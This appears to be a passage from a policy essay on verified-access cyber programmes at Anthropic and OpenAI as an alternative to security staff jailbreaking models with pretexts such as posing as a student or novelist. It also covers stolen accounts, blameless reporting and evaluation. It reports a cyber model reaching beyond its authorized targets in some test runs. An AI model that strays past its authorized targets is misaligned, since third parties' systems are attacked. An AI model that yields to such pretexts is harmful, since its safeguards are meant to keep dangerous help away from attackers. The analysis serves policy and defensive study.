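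Rewording the question took her about a minute, so while an infection is spreading, the jailbreak is easier than seeking approved access from the first stage, before Anthropic has received anything to review. Even a two-day review would come too late. If she only wanted to write a detection rule for next month, she could wait for approval. The jailbreak would then become tempting if the account owner ignored her or the company lacked the right controls.

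The delay is worse for penetration testers. A tester whose contract starts next week can't rely on a review that should take two weeks and is running late. Rejection can be worse than delay, depending on the provider. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, but according to OpenAI's August help page, Daybreak verification allowed no retries or appeals. A rejected team can switch models, give up the work or jailbreak the model.

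An organization faces the main delay only once, however. Suppose that an application takes six hours of staff time and that an analyst spends ten minutes rewording a request after each false refusal. Avoiding 36 refusals would make up for the time spent applying, and five analysts who each met two a week would reach that number in less than four weeks. But the account owner does the application while the analysts save the time, so the owner may see little reason to hurry. Approved access works best as an alternative to jailbreaking when the employer applies before it has an emergency.

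Once the analyst has access, she can ask her question plainly, although some requests are still blocked. One customer received Anthropic's email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) in September, under the older single-level scheme. It limited the approval to one Anthropic account and the uses listed in the application. Anthropic still blocked ransomware development and mass data theft, and offered a form for reporting legitimate work blocked by mistake.

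If an automated check flags the analyst's session, a reviewer can compare her plain request with her employer's description of its work. If she had used the university story, the reviewer would have seen a supposed student asking about malware from an insurance company's account. The review is still a risk for the employer, because Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation.

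### Accounts worth stealing

A thief who steals an ordinary login still has to jailbreak the model to get an exploit, but one who steals a Daybreak Red login can ask for it directly, so there may be no jailbreak for a detector to find. Approved access could therefore make jailbreaks a better warning sign while allowing some of the most dangerous misuse to happen without a jailbreak.

Hackers already buy American identities on the black market to reach restricted models, along with tools for getting round safeguards, according to Cynthia Kaiser, a former official in the FBI's cyber division. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports her claim but gives no figures for the size of the trade.

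Both developers have added protection against theft. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a physical security key since September, and by default it accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. Anthropic expects Red Team customers to run background checks and have staff use devices the organization controls. These measures make it harder for someone in another country to use a stolen password. They do less to stop an employee who sells his own access or an applicant who has bought a real person's identity.

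Verification can also fail without an attacker. In August, OpenAI said it had removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. They had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

An honest user with a less restricted model can also do damage by accident, because the model may attack unauthorized systems. OpenAI tested for this by surrounding a difficult target with services that were easy to break into. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber went outside its authorized targets in 5.51% of runs without added safety instructions, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. However, many Red customers were only just getting access to GPT-5.6-Cyber at the time.

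### Who is left out

Anthropic's Red Team tier is open to small testing firms, but they need a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers and recent evidence of their work, such as a client reference. An in-house team needs proof of an established security programme, such as a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. Independent researchers can get only Defense access. Each requirement helps keep impostors out, but a competent two-person firm in its first year may fail several.

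Some institutions have trouble getting approved access because of their customers. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because others might pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

The bank's fraud investigator may not fit the programme either. Anthropic's Defense tier includes employees who regularly do security work, but its list of permitted tasks does not mention writing phishing emails for staff training. The Red Team tier covers imitating an attacker, but it is for teams whose core work is offensive. Her novelist story remains the quicker option until someone at Anthropic tells her which tier applies.

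Both companies are trying to widen access. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. This funding can help organizations that can't afford the model, but not those that can't produce the required evidence. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* acknowledges that too many defenders still lack access.

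Gaps in coverage limit how much approved access can do for monitoring. If approved staff account for a share $c$ of honest jailbreaks, and approval stops a fraction $e$ of theirs, the number falls from $L$ to

$$L' = L(1-ce)$$

If $c$ is 0.6 and $e$ is 0.9, the 20,000 honest jailbreaks in the earlier monitoring example would fall to 9,200. The malicious share of flagged sessions would roughly double, from 0.5% to about 1.1%, but a reviewer would still have to read more than 90 sessions to find a malicious one. Approving the remaining 40% of users would help more than perfecting the service for those who already have access.

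### Exceptions that become routine

NASA's waivers were approved exceptions too, and they helped managers keep flying the shuttle with a faulty joint. An exemption for security staff differs in that it may remove a block that never suited their work. But later uses may be less reasonable than the one that was approved. A team that Anthropic approved to investigate infections at the team's own company might start testing a supplier's network without the supplier's permission.

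The access can also spread to people who don't need it. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval applies to every user, and the Defense tier has no default limit on the number of users. Anthropic advises larger customers to treat each grant like any other privileged access and give none to staff who don't do security work. Its help page lists when the company may withdraw a grant but doesn't mention an expiry date. With an expiry date, somebody would have to consider whether the team still needed the access, although NASA's repeated reviews show that renewal can become a formality.

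Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes customers' frustration in June when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, including vetted users. A team that moved to another developer's model would have had to apply for access there or start jailbreaking it. Losing access this way gives staff a reason to keep their old jailbreak prompts.

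### Reporting without blame

Some staff will keep jailbreaking models even if approval is quick, and the developer can only fix the weaknesses they find if somebody reports them. Aviation has long faced this problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

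The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating in 1976. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report for details. They then remove anything that identifies that person and circulate the lessons.

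Pilots who report also get limited protection. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Copying these terms exactly would do little for the analyst, because she reworded her request on purpose. A scheme for jailbreaks would have to protect some people who broke the rules deliberately. It could cover only those whose employer had authorized the work, who reported the violation before anyone caught them, and who caused no harm. A thief could not easily pass as authorized if somebody checked with the employer.

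Existing contracts give customers reason to hesitate. The terms on OpenAI's application form require a customer to report suspected unauthorized use immediately, including use by its own staff for an unapproved purpose. OpenAI can then suspend access without a refund. If the misuse leads to a third-party claim, the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. OpenAI has good reasons to hold customers responsible for dangerous accounts, but an employer's lawyers may decide it is safer not to ask how staff get their answers.

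After the Fable 5 shutdown, CNAS proposed a government process for handling reported jailbreaks. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, would run it. They would receive each report, reproduce the technique and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. They would then grade the severity on the four axes described earlier, share the findings within the government, and authorize any publication in a way that limited the danger.

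The government's response would depend on the jailbreak's grade. For a minor jailbreak, the developer might only have to fix the weakness. For more serious ones, the response could extend to restricting the model to verified users or closing public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences. CNAS proposes adding monthly meetings with developers to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

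Testing a technique on several models would address the failure that led to the TWA crash, which was that one company knew of a danger and another did not. A pretext that works on Claude may also work on ChatGPT, but Anthropic can fix only its own model.

But the proposal has no equivalent of NASA's independence. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the Fable 5 directive, and the NSA belongs to the Department of War, which was fighting Anthropic in court. A developer could fear that forwarding a customer's report would get its model shut down again. CNAS also designed the process for incidents that might threaten national security, and its recommendations include no protection for an employee who reports her own jailbreak. If thousands of analysts reported ordinary pretexts, the agencies would need someone to sort the reports first.

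An employee is more likely to report a phrase that gets past a safeguard if she receives something better in return, such as temporary approval to ask the same question plainly. She also needs a written promise that neither her employer nor the developer will punish her, and a form that takes only minutes to complete. If the developer later told her what it had changed, she would have a reason to report again. These suggestions are drawn from the studies of nurses and office workers and would need testing on people who use AI models.

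### How to tell whether it works

If approved access replaces circumvention, jailbreak rates should fall among staff who receive it. Researchers could test this using Anthropic's backlog of Red Team applications, by comparing firms that got approval early with similar firms still waiting. If jailbreak rates fell only at the approved firms, that would be good evidence that approval caused the drop.

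The researchers would have to count jailbreaks across each whole company, since employees without approved access might keep jailbreaking. They would need an anonymous survey as well as the developer's logs, because staff might have found phrases that no classifier catches. More reports of bypasses could be a good sign if the number of jailbreaks in the survey was stable or falling. A larger share of the remaining jailbreaks should turn out to be malicious.

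Anthropic's help page and OpenAI's August announcement give no jailbreak rates for verified users. OpenAI reported how many advanced requests its models complete, and Glasswing's results are counts of vulnerabilities. These figures show what approved users can do with their access, but they would be the same if those users still kept a shared file of jailbreaks for requests their access doesn't cover.
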